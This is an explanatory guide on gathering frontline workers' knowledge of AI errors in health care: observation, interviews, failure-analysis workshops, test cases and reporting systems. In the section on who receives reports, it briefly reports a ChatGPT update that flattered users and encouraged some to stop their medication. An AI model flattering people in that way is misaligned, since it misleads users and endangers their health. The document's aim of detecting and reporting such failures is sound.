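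Home health aides, one of the review's three cases, help elderly and disabled people with bathing, cooking and cleaning, and watch for changes in their health. Because they work in private homes, other health professionals rarely see what they do. A nurse told the researcher Paul Osterman that when something changes, aides "notice but are not taken seriously". A 2022 literature survey found only nine studies of technology meant to support aides. In seven, aides were just one of several groups of users, and none measured the long-term effect on aides.

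Governments and companies have invested heavily in care robots that would do some of the aides' tasks. A review of 27 papers found that the robots seldom saved time, because care workers had to operate and maintain them. Aides worried that software for matching them with clients did not account for personality and compassion, and would further reduce their limited contact with the agency. Doctors fared better because they could ignore tools that did not help them, which gave developers a reason to ask doctors what they wanted.

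This focused literature review does not measure how common the loop is. The researchers chose teaching, social work and home care because they had worked with people in those jobs, and did not compare successful and failed systems across a representative set of occupations. Early decision tools for doctors also failed after developers built them without consulting doctors, so low status cannot be the whole explanation. The six elements are still useful as questions to ask about a particular deployment.

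In their review, Kawakami and colleagues also recommend paying workers directly for their time and recruiting them through unions or worker advocates, because a manager who controls access to workers can influence what researchers hear. They add that care workers tend to talk about their clients' needs unless someone prompts them to discuss their own. An interviewer should therefore ask separately how the system affects the worker's own day.

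### Watching the work and asking about it

Once the deployer has chosen the participants, the simplest way to learn what they know is to sit beside them while they work. The observer picks an ordinary session and notes each time the worker corrects, repeats or ignores something the system produced. At the next pause, the observer asks about that act. "Why did you take that picture again?" will usually get a better answer than "Do you have problems with the system?" The observer then follows the output to the next person who uses it. Finally, the observer tells the worker what seemed to be happening, so that the worker can correct any misunderstanding.

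*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example, a Google field study in Thailand. The researchers watched and interviewed nurses who used an AI system to check photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. They regularly visited 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

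In the laboratory, the system was over 90% accurate and gave results in under ten minutes. But Google had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject poor ones. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning, some of whom had been waiting since 6 a.m.

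Engineers could have counted the rejected images from their logs. By visiting the clinics, the researchers also learned that the lighting varied between them, that nurses believed some of the rejected images showed healthy eyes, and that an unnecessary referral could make a patient miss a day's work. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, puts the system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease at 94.7%. That figure doesn't show what the researchers learned in the clinics, and a system that accurate can still send patients on unnecessary trips.

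The nurses could have been wrong about the rejected images. Most felt able to spot the disease but not to grade it, and one told Beede and colleagues, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." Google's response allowed for such errors by having eye specialists review each rejected image alongside the patient's records before any referral, instead of referring every patient with a rejected image.

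Observation shows how people do the work, including their workarounds, which are unofficial ways of coping with a system that does not fit the job. It is a good first choice when a system is new to a site or nobody yet knows what to ask. Eight months of visits is a large commitment, but a small deployer could learn a lot from two or three sessions at each site. The main weakness is that an observer will seldom be present for a rare failure, which even a full-time worker may see only once in several weeks. People may also behave differently when someone is watching, like the restaurant crew that followed the automated schedule for a while after each check.

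Sometimes an observer cannot interrupt or even be present. The anaesthesia study *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* used earlier observations to write scenarios of complex but normal operations, then asked experts to talk through them. For work in private homes, a journal may be the best substitute for an observer. For Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality*, workers in India, sub-Saharan Africa and the United States used journals and interviews to describe their experience of AI.

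### Interviewing a worker about a hard case

The critical decision method is a structured interview about a difficult event that the worker has handled. Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in the 1980s with fire commanders, and it is now common in health research. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, found 36 studies that used it, more than used any other technique of its kind.

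As Klein and MacGregor describe it, the interviewer goes over the same event several times:

1. The worker and interviewer choose an event in which experience made a difference or someone made an error. They prefer one from the past three months, although people often remember dramatic events well for a year or more.
2. The worker tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible.
3. Together they draw up a timeline of what happened and what the worker knew at each point, often with a sketch of the scene.
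4. The interviewer asks what the worker noticed, and what changed the worker's understanding of the situation.
5. At each decision, the interviewer asks what else the worker could have done, what information was missing, and what a less experienced person might have done.

Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids to the dialysis patient would suit this method. In the fourth step, Hart would describe the catheter, which he saw and the alert did not mention. In the fifth, the interviewer would ask him whether a newly qualified nurse would have noticed it and refused. If Hart thought not, the hospital would have a reason to look for similar patients who did receive the fluids. With an AI system, the interviewer should also compare the timeline with the system's log, because a worker may misremember an alert's timing or wording.

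These interviews mainly produce a list of cues and the circumstances in which each one matters. Interviews with paramedics, for example, produced a list of the signs they used to recognise heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared, and the list became the basis for a training video. The interviews can also reveal a comparison with a past event that the worker made but didn't mention. One fire commander had ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that crashed into the street when its supports burned away.

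Fast decisions are harder for workers to explain. Klein and MacGregor found that commanders had less conscious access to their cues when they recognised a situation at once, as Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge would predict. Workers also know how the event ended, which can make a lucky guess feel like foresight. The interviewer has to separate what the worker saw at the time from what they worked out later.

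A deployer might allow an hour or two for each interview and several more for the analysis, which takes some skill. The method is worth the effort for rare and serious events that an observer would be unlikely to see, but it is less suitable for routine work. *Designing for implementation*, a Canadian study of how trauma staff screen patients for intimate partner violence, used the critical decision method for unusual cases and a different interview for typical ones. In the second kind of interview, the researchers broke the task into parts and asked what knowledge each required.

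### Running a failure analysis workshop

Both of these methods start from work that has already happened, whereas a failure mode and effects analysis also tries to identify failures that nobody has seen yet. People from each role involved map the process step by step. For each step, they list possible failure modes, along with their causes, effects and any existing safeguards. They then rate each failure mode for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and usually multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number". They agree on actions for the worst failure modes and name someone responsible for each action.

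The staff time needed depends on the process. The Finnish teams had three to six members and met for two to four hours in total. They found 59 failure modes in eight processes using about 100 hours of staff time, or roughly 12 hours per process. Some units still couldn't spare the time, and seven of 19 proposed assessments were abandoned. By contrast, Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024) spent about 100 hours on a single process and roughly another 100 on preparation. Their *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* covers a German hospital's AI-driven radiotherapy machine, which adjusts each patient's treatment to that day's scan.

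The German team had listed 122 failure modes at a workshop before the machine treated its first patient. During the first year, staff recorded 126 irregularities, most of which routine checks caught in time. Many matched the original list, but others were unexpected. In one case, the treatment area had only just fitted the machine's field during planning. By the day of treatment, the patient had shifted slightly or the anatomy had changed, so the area no longer fitted and the new plan was unusable. A few accidental clicks could also stop the software from updating certain outlines.

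A workshop is most useful before a launch or a major change, and again after some months of use, when participants can draw on experience. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, physicists and software developers asked language models to suggest risks that earlier analyses of a radiotherapy planning tool had missed. This may lengthen the list with little effort, but someone who knows the work still has to judge which suggestions are realistic.

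### A worked example

Suppose a patient has taken a high dose of a steroid for months, and the doctor tells them to reduce it in four weekly steps and then stop. The AI scribe's draft says only that the patient will "taper the steroid as discussed". This example is invented, but the doctors in the hospital study did complain that their scribe gave too little detail on how to taper drugs.

The engineers and the clinic staff separately rate this failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The engineers give it 5, 2 and 3, which multiply to 30. The clinic staff give it 9, 4 and 7, which multiply to 252. When the workshop leader asks for reasons, the two groups turn out to be picturing different things.

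| Rating | Engineers' reason | Clinic staff's reason | How to find out more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: 5 or 9 | The patient heard the schedule from the doctor, so the note is a backup | Patients forget and phone the clinic, where a nurse reads the schedule from the note; stopping a steroid suddenly can be dangerous | Trace who uses the note after the visit, and for what |
| Frequency: 2 or 4 | The schedule was rarely missing in the test recordings | This clinic prescribes far more steroids than the clinics in the test | Count the visits that include a taper, and the share of their notes that omit it |
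| Difficulty of detection: 3 or 7 | A doctor reads every draft | Doctors read quickly, and the draft looks complete without the schedule | Remove the schedule from some practice drafts and see how many doctors notice |

The reasons behind the ratings are more useful than either product, because they identify what the groups need to find out. The engineers did not know about the phone calls, and the staff had not seen the test results. Averaging the ratings would give 7 × 3 × 5 = 105, which neither group believes and which hides their disagreement. The staff could still be wrong, since one frightening case could have led them to overestimate the frequency.

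Participants should therefore write down their ratings before discussing them. In the Finnish workshops, each team agreed on its ratings through discussion and nobody scored individually, so the ratings don't show any initial disagreement. The German participants scored on their own and left blanks where they were unsure, which is better, although the team then ranked the failures by average score.

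There is also a mathematical objection to the product. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* points out that the ratings are ordinal, which means they show order but not distance. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by another rating has no clear meaning. The ranking can depend on arbitrary labels. Suppose fault A has ratings of 9, 2 and 2, for a product of 36, and fault B has 3, 4 and 4, for a product of 48, so B ranks higher. If the hospital had labelled B's level of severity 2 instead of 3, with all the levels still in the same order, B's product would be 32 and A would rank higher, even though neither fault had changed.

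Products from different hospitals are not comparable either. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of studies in children's hospitals, lists one study that treated any product above 65 as high risk and another, which used a different scale, that set the limit at 150. A team can still use the product for a rough first sort, but it should examine every failure with a high severity rating, even if the product is small.

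### Turning an account into a test case

When a doctor reports that the scribe "lost the taper", an engineer needs more detail to turn that report into a test. Under *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing AI failures in hospitals, frontline staff record the clinical facts, their own role, the tool, what it produced and what it should safely have produced, what they did next, any actual or potential harm, and how they noticed the problem. Investigators recover the technical details, such as the exact input, the software version and the logs.

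The safe output is the item engineers are least likely to be able to supply. For the steroid patient, the doctor might say that the note must give all four doses, the length of each step and the date of the last tablet. A note that omits any of these then fails the test. The investigator uses the recording of the visit as the input if the clinic has kept it and is allowed to use it for this purpose. Otherwise, the doctor and a colleague can act out the conversation.

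One case is a narrow test, so the engineer adds variations. The doctor might correct a dose halfway through, the patient might repeat the schedule wrongly, or the dose might rise instead of fall. At least one case should contain no taper, to check whether the system has started adding tapers that nobody mentioned. The engineer should run each case several times, because a language model can produce different notes from the same conversation.

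Workers can also write test cases without waiting for something to go wrong. At a workshop described in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), a clinician in each group explained how they worked. The group then thought of tasks the clinician might use a language model for, wrote realistic requests and reported any harmful answers. Participants didn't need previous experience with language models because the session began with a short practice exercise.

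The person who gave the original account should check the finished test, because an engineer may have removed the detail that caused the failure. For example, the doctor may have explained the taper at the door, while the patient was putting on a coat and a nurse was asking about the next appointment. The scribe may pass if the test re-enacts this in a quiet room with one person speaking at a time, even though it would fail in the clinic.

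## Building a channel for reporting AI errors

Interviews and workshops take place on only a few days a year, so a deployer also needs a way for workers to report an error on the day they notice it. Most hospitals already have an incident system where staff report falls, medication mistakes and faulty equipment. Adding AI errors to it is the easiest plan, although these systems have so far collected very little about AI.

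### Why general incident systems miss AI

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives staff at its hospitals two general-purpose chat tools, which some use to draft clinical notes and summarise records. The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) searched the hospitals' incident system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none, according to VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Yet in 90 days staff wrote 1,303 posts and replies on an internal site for feedback and discussion about one of the tools. Many of these were probably tips and questions, but a safety manager who watched only the incident system would have missed any problems staff raised there.

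The form was part of the problem because its list of causes had no entry for AI. A safety manager could file an event under what happened to the patient, such as a wrong dose, and never mention the chat tool. The VA's patient safety centre asked for an AI entry in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, made no formal decision. The VA also could not tell which notes AI had helped to write, so nobody could go back and look for similar errors. After VA OIG raised these concerns in January 2026, the patient safety centre made plans to add an AI category and teach staff to recognise AI-related events.

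An AI category on a reporting form helps only if the person filling in the form knows that AI was involved. Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority searched its state database and examined a limited sample of reports involving AI. In most of them, AI had prevented or detected a problem. For example, software had found something on a scan that a person had missed. In other cases it had warned that a patient was about to get out of bed, although staff often arrived too late to prevent a fall.

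Incident reports can undercount AI errors, so a tally of them doesn't establish that AI prevents more problems than it causes. When software catches a finding that a radiologist missed, the report mentions the software because it revealed the miss. When the software misses the finding too, there may be no report, or the report may mention only the radiologist. The Patient Safety Authority describes a similar case in which a clinician follows a poor AI recommendation and nobody identifies the mistake until much later. It now asks staff to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the report, name the software or device, and describe the full context, which should make such reports easier to find.

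National reports about medical devices have had the same weaknesses for years. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 events involving AI that manufacturers, health workers and patients reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over six years. Problems with acquiring the data the AI needed accounted for 82%, and problems with the device itself, including its algorithms, for 11%. These figures may partly reflect which problems people notice, because a wrong prediction from a good scan is harder to spot than an unusable scan.

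Most AI medical devices have no adverse event reports. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, but these concerned only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those they studied. Some of the others may be very safe, and some may be little used or failing without anyone noticing, but the lack of reports does not show which. Finding the relevant reports is also slow, because the standard device codes do not identify AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* relied partly on screening entries by hand.

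### A button in the tool or the existing system

The main alternative is a button inside the AI tool. The worker can press it while looking at the mistake, and the software can attach the details. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes such a button at a university hospital in Brussels, where a chat assistant answers doctors' questions about a patient's record. Doctors could rate each answer, choose a reason from a list and add a comment.

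In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. They gave a reason for 26 of these and a comment for 18. Griot and colleagues think that busy doctors had little incentive to rate an answer that was good enough, and that each extra click reduced responses. They did not compare designs to test this, but responses did fall at each step. Feedback declined further when the hospital opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students, so a deployer should not expect the response rate of an enthusiastic pilot group to last.

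Another option is to ask workers to click a button for every output. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed radiologists and AI developers in Thailand about software for chest X-rays. They propose that radiologists confirm or reject the AI's finding with a single click, and optionally mark where the error is and add a comment. This would show how many outputs the radiologists had judged as well as how many they rejected. But these radiologists read about 31 chest X-rays a day and could easily start clicking "confirm" by reflex.

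A button is available only to people who use the tool. A pharmacist who questions a dose in an AI-drafted note may never open the scribe that drafted it, and when an alert fails to appear, staff have nothing on the screen to click. An incident system is open to all staff and already has people who investigate reports, but its form usually takes longer to complete.

Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes how Duke Health, a North Carolina hospital group that manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag to its existing safety system so that staff can indicate that an algorithm was involved. Staff can report problems that are not safety events to a separate inbox, and clinicians who understand AI help to review the reports. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at another hospital group, MedStar Health, calls a similar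 mechanism there a "weak solution" because staff may blame a problem on something other than the AI.

One way around this is for the form to ask workers which software or device they were using, instead of whether AI was involved. A reviewer with a list of the organisation's AI products can then flag the reports that involve AI. Most deployers will need both a button and the incident system, with all AI-related reports going to the same reviewers so that they can recognise a fault reported through both.

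### What the comments on an AI scribe can show

Dai and colleagues studied feedback that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) submitted through a comment box in an AI scribe's app. Physicians used the scribe for 50,123 visits between June 2024 and October 2025. The 467 comments cover only 0.93% of those visits, and a small minority of the physicians wrote all the comments.

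The researchers used software to group comments with similar wording. They discarded the groups unrelated to safety, which contained praise, fragments such as "Hi", and repeated remarks about the last letter of "legs" in "restless legs syndrome". They then grouped the remaining 390 comments again. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%), concerned wrong drug names, doses and instructions. Comments in other groups reported that the scribe had omitted discussions of surgical risks or attributed statements to the wrong person.

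These comments are good evidence that the scribe makes such errors with real patients, and a single detailed comment can be enough for engineers to know what to test. But the comments can't be used to measure how often the errors happen. Seventy-two comments in 50,123 visits is about one in 700, which would be the error rate only if doctors had noticed and reported every medication error.

The true number could be far higher. *One note in three* found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes written by three scribes. If the UCSF scribe made errors as often, about 15,700 of its drafts contained an error, and the 390 comments covered at most 2.5% of those drafts. The real share could be larger, since the study may have counted errors too small for a doctor to consider worth reporting.

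The comments also do not show that 18.5% of the scribe's errors concern medication. Doctors may report drug errors more readily because they are dangerous. The percentage also depends on how the researchers sorted the comments. The 390 "safety-related" comments include 95 in groups about wording or formatting, and excluding those would raise the medication share to 24%. Some of the other groups also include medication errors.

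To limit the influence of prolific commenters, the researchers repeated the analysis with at most ten comments from each doctor. The medication group then had 21 of 101 comments, a similar share to before, so its share doesn't depend on one person. The sleep medicine group still had 13 comments, at least three of which must have come from doctors other than the sleep specialist. This suggests that other doctors had also encountered the problem the specialist described.

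A manager should be equally careful with trends. If the number of comments halves after an update, the scribe may have improved, or the doctors may have tired of commenting.

An occasional survey can reach some of the doctors who never comment. In the same study, 279 physicians answered open questions about the scribes they used, although only 50 used the one with the comment box. They mentioned wrong immunisation records and the burden of heavy editing, and some praised the scribes for preventing mistakes that doctors make when they type while listening. A comment box designed to collect errors will collect less about these benefits.

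### Free text or categories

Categories are quick to choose and easy to count, but the counts can be misleading, as the Brussels pilot shows. One doctor gave an answer a positive rating, then wrote that the assistant had misreported which eye muscles a surgeon had operated on. A count of negative ratings would have missed this potentially serious error. Another doctor chose "hallucination" because the assistant said the team was considering palliative care, which was true but not yet in the notes. A third chose "other" and wrote "incomplete information", although "omission" was on the list.

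Free text can also point to a cause. One of the six doctors who chose "omission" added that the assistant seemed able to see imaging reports but not pathology reports. Griot and colleagues traced this to pathology results that the hospital's system had indexed incorrectly. Three of the six left no comment, so the researchers had no details to investigate in those cases.

The disadvantage of free text is that someone has to read and sort it. At UCSF, the software's first attempt left 148 comments ungrouped, even though many clearly concerned safety. Dai and colleagues suggest the form should do more to direct doctors towards safety risks.

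*AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* describes a system that combines the two approaches. A nurse speaks or types an account, and a language model suggests a category and checks whether the sequence of events is complete. The nurse confirms or changes the result, and a head nurse reviews it. *Nurse and Other Healthcare Managers' Experiences and Recommendations for Patient Incident Reporting* describes a common complaint from managers who handle incident reports, that people often classify similar incidents differently. SAFE-Nurse could help with this. But a tired nurse may accept a plausible wrong category just as readily as a plausible wrong diagnosis, so the reviewer should keep the nurse's original words.

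It makes sense for most deployers to ask workers to describe the error in a sentence or two of their own words, and to use categories only for things workers can easily judge, such as whether the error reached a patient. The reviewer can decide later whether the fault was a hallucination, an omission or a missing data feed.

### Errors only or near misses too

A channel that accepts only errors that caused harm will miss many of the errors workers catch. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study of a language model that advised staff at primary care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation. A channel limited to errors that reached the patient's record would have missed the other 48, or 42%. Those 48 are just as useful to an engineer,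 because the model produced a harmful recommendation each time.

Some tools, however, make too many errors for workers to report every near miss. If about three in ten scribe drafts contain an error, a doctor who sees 15 patients a day would have four or five drafts to report each day, and would soon stop reporting any. The deployer can instead ask for reports only of errors that could have caused harm or that keep recurring. Software can find spelling mistakes by comparing each draft with the version the doctor signed. Workers should also be able to report a pattern, such as "it has been getting doses wrong since Monday", without attaching a specific case.

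### Named, confidential or anonymous reports

Anyone who handles a named report can see who sent it. Only the few people who need to ask questions know who sent a confidential report, and nobody knows who sent an anonymous one. Fear of blame, covered in the next section, is a strong reason for hiding names. VA OIG notes that guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommends "voluntary, blinded reporting" of AI safety events.

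Full anonymity makes reports harder to use. A reviewer cannot ask what the doctor said to the patient, or tell the reporter what the investigation found. It is also hard to tell whether 50 reports came from 50 people or from one. The UCSF researchers recognised the sleep specialist's influence only because they knew which comments came from the same doctor. A random code for each reporter would show which reports came from the same person without revealing a name.

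Anonymity is also hard to guarantee when the software attaches details to a report automatically. The time, the clinic and the patient's record can identify the worker even if the form doesn't ask for a name. A deployer should not promise anonymity for reports made through the tool unless it removes these details, and they are often what engineers need most. Confidential reports are a better default, with a separate anonymous route for people who would otherwise say nothing.

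### An urgent route that can stop the system

Some errors cannot wait for a reviewer to read a form. In Brussels, the project team sorts reports as they arrive and reviews them together at monthly meetings. This process is reasonable for a missing family doctor's name, but a scribe that starts listing one patient's drugs in another patient's notes could affect hundreds of people in a day. In three of the six groups interviewed for the study of incident managers, participants wanted the reporting software to raise an immediate alarm for serious events and near misses.

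The nurse in Pennsylvania who discovered the pager failure had people to call at 10 p.m. on a Sunday. For an AI system, the equivalent is a phone number that reaches someone on every shift with the authority and technical means to stop the system. If only the supplier can switch it off, the deployer should find out before launch how long that takes on a weekend.

Stopping the whole system is not always the safest response. A hospital that switches off its sepsis alerts because they fail for dialysis patients also loses them for everyone else. The person on call might instead warn staff, turn off one function, restrict the system to certain patients or return to an earlier version. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend agreeing on the criteria for such responses in advance and planning how staff will work while the system is down. For example, a deployer could decide to suspend any function that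 mixes up two patients even once.

Workers need to know when to use the urgent route, and the simplest test is whether the error could be harming someone else right now. Some calls will be false alarms, but a deployer that criticises workers for them will receive fewer calls about real failures.

### A minimal report form

The worker should have to supply only information the software cannot record. In the form below, the worker answers five questions, the software attaches the technical details, and a reviewer adds the rest later. The example continues the invented case of an AI scribe that omits a steroid patient's schedule. The last column shows the matching item from the 12 that Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose for reports of AI incidents in health care.

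| Field | Who supplies it | Example | Matching item in the 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | Worker | "The note left out the steroid schedule" | None |
| What should the system have produced or done? | Worker | "List all four doses, the length of each step and the date of the last tablet" | None |
| What did you do next? | Worker | "I added the schedule before signing" | User response; downstream action |
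| Did it affect a patient or a decision? | Worker (yes, no or don't know) | No | Part of event severity |
| Could it be affecting someone else now? | Worker (yes, no or don't know) | Don't know | None |
| Product and version | Software | Scribe, version 4.2 | Product and version |
| Time and place | Software | 3 March, 10:40, Clinic B | Clinical setting |
| Input | Software | Link to the recording of the visit | Input state |
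| Output | Software | The original draft, with any confidence score | Output and uncertainty |
| Worker's changes | Software | The signed note | User response |
| Intended use | Reviewer | Drafting notes of clinic visits | Intended use |
| Severity and affected group | Reviewer | Potentially serious; patients reducing a steroid dose | Event severity; affected subgroup |
| Earlier cases and action taken | Reviewer | Two similar reports; supplier informed | Recurrence; corrective action |
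| Number of uses | Reviewer, from the usage log | 2,300 visits that month | Exposure denominator |

If the worker answers "yes" to the fifth question, the form should immediately display the urgent phone number. The answer to the second question gives engineers the safe output they need for a test case, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin's list has no equivalent item. Their list is better suited to comparing incidents across hospitals, though they say that nobody has yet validated their approach in practice. A nurse could not answer all 12 of its items between patients, and should not have to. Few would know the software version, and none could supply the denominator, the number of times staff used the system.

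The software should record the version when it produces the output, because the supplier may have updated the product by the time anyone reports the error. It should also save the output itself, because processing the same visit again might not reproduce the mistake. The Brussels hospital keeps version records that let its staff trace each answer to a particular model.

Inputs and outputs often contain private information, so a link that follows the usual rules for access to the patient's record is safer than a copy in a reporting database. But the deployer must make sure nobody deletes the recording before the reviewer sees it. The form also has to work when there is nothing to attach. For an alert that never came, the worker enters the approximate time and identifies the patient, and the reviewer looks for the missing records.

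### Who should receive the reports

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares channels run by the supplier, the deployer and an outside organisation. A supplier has the most technical information and can repair the system itself. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update about a week after users began complaining online that it flattered them and encouraged some to stop taking their medication. But a supplier can also ignore reports or keep the results to itself. A deployer such as a hospital can change how its staff use the tool and pressure the supplier. An outside organisation can publicise a problem, but it usually has neither the logs nor control of the system.

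In a frontline programme, the deployer should normally receive reports first and pass the relevant ones to the supplier. Someone must also look for patterns across the reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the financial company involved, which has to respond. That may help the person who complained, but one group of researchers knows of no enforcement action or legislation that followed from patterns in the complaints. The US system for reporting vaccine side effects, by contrast, is used to look for problems that appear unusually often. Its reports helped show that the raised risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men.

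A single hospital may see a rare fault only once, which is a reason to also send reports to an organisation that collects them from many hospitals. In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, expanded its Problem Reporting Network to include suspected AI errors, whether or not they reached a patient. The network has collected reports about medical devices since 1972, and is free and confidential. Clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report with recommendations to manufacturers, health care providers and regulators. ECRI can only encourage a manufacturer to correct the fault, according to its *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*, and hospitals still have to submit any reports the law requires.

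ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. These are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often errors occurred, and the announcement doesn't explain how ECRI chose the respondents. The most useful figure may be the 35% who were unsure, since many of them are responsible for knowing about such errors.

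ECRI can recognise when several hospitals report the same fault, but it cannot look up the details in their logs. A report of only "the AI scribe got a dose wrong" will be hard to match with any other. If reports include the version and the original output, ECRI might be able to link those from two hospitals that have each seen the error once.

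## Making it safe and worthwhile for workers to report

Workers who notice an AI error may not report it, even when they have a form for doing so. About half of patient safety events go unreported, according to US government data cited in TechTarget's *ECRI: AI's diagnostic capabilities pose patient safety risk in 2026*. That figure covers all events, not just those involving AI. ECRI blames complicated reporting systems and workplaces where staff do not feel safe speaking up, so a shorter form can address only the first cause.

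### Why a well-run unit may report more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, studied drug errors on eight hospital units. Trained investigators counted the errors while she surveyed staff about leadership and teamwork. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, recounts that she expected the best-led units to have the fewest errors, but they tended to have more. The link grew slightly stronger after adjusting for severity of illness, so sicker patients did not explain it. Edmondson concluded that the number of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may be the bigger factor when errors have serious consequences.

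Another researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, then spent a couple of days on each unit. He found large differences in how nurse managers treated mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes a nurse on a punitive unit who was "made to feel like a two-year-old" after making an error. On the open units, managers often discussed their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson calls the climate on the open units psychological safety, the shared belief that people can admit a mistake or raise a concern without being humiliated or punished.

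Suppose the staff of one ward make 40 errors a month and report a tenth of them, while the staff of another make 20 and report half. The second ward is safer, but it will have ten reports a month and the first will have four.

Eight units is a small sample, and later findings are mixed. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute-care hospitals*, a systematic review, found that four of six studies linked positive safety attitudes to fewer medication errors. Most of these relied on nurses' own accounts of errors, and nurses who like their unit may remember fewer. However, one used incident records and still found fewer errors on units with a good safety culture. Another review, *Psychological safety and patient safety*, found a significant link between the two in only five of nine studies. It also warns that a low reporting rate can reflect either good teamwork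 or fear.

Hospitals can differ more in recorded errors than they plausibly do in actual safety. In *Relationships between nurse managers' work activities, nurses' job satisfaction, patient satisfaction*, two hospitals recorded nearly 10 and 15 times as many medication errors as a third. Units whose nurse managers spent more time on planning and evaluation also recorded more errors, perhaps because those managers looked harder for them.

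A ward may send in no reports about an AI system because its staff are afraid of their manager. A deployer that praises the ward with the fewest reports gives staff on every other ward a reason to stop reporting.

### Blame

Workers can get into trouble whether they follow an AI system's recommendation or reject it. A nurse may have to explain why they missed the error in a wrong recommendation, or why they rejected a correct one. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, argues that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. According to HIT Consultant (2026), a panel convened by the American Nurses Association in April 2026 found the division of liability between nurse, hospital and developer dangerously ambiguous, and warned that nurses could put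 their licences at risk. While liability is unclear, a nurse who reports an AI error they first accepted is admitting to a mistake for which they could be held responsible.

The usual remedy is a "just culture", in which managers do not punish honest mistakes but still act against recklessness. Most of the evidence for it comes from surveys. *Testing the association between the enabling and enacting factors of patient safety* compared three possible influences on nurses: support from their supervisor, support from hospital management, and psychological safety. Only psychological safety was linked to every outcome measured, including the nurses' intention to report errors and their willingness to voice concerns. But nurses who say in a survey that they intend to report errors may still not report one to a manager who dislikes bad news.

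Staff will probably learn more from what managers do than from the policy. A ward manager could open a team meeting by describing a wrong AI output they had accepted. The deployer should also promise in writing not to discipline anyone who overrides the system in good faith, or who promptly reports having followed a wrong output.

### How American aviation protects people who report

American aviation has had a written promise of this kind for more than 50 years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the industry and can suspend a pilot's certificate, which gives pilots a strong reason to keep quiet. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, investigators found after a 1974 airline crash that people in aviation were not sharing what they knew. The FAA launched the Aviation Safety Reporting System the following year. The FAA funds the system, but the space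 agency NASA receives and analyses the reports. NASA staffs it with active and retired pilots, retired controllers and retired mechanics, who can understand what a report describes.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what happens to a report:

1. NASA screens it. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, all with the reporter's name attached.
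2. For other reports, NASA can contact the reporter with questions, using an identification strip on the form.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy.
4. NASA deletes any other details that could identify the reporter or anyone else named.
5. NASA promptly passes on urgent hazards without the names, and publishes periodic findings for the industry and the public.

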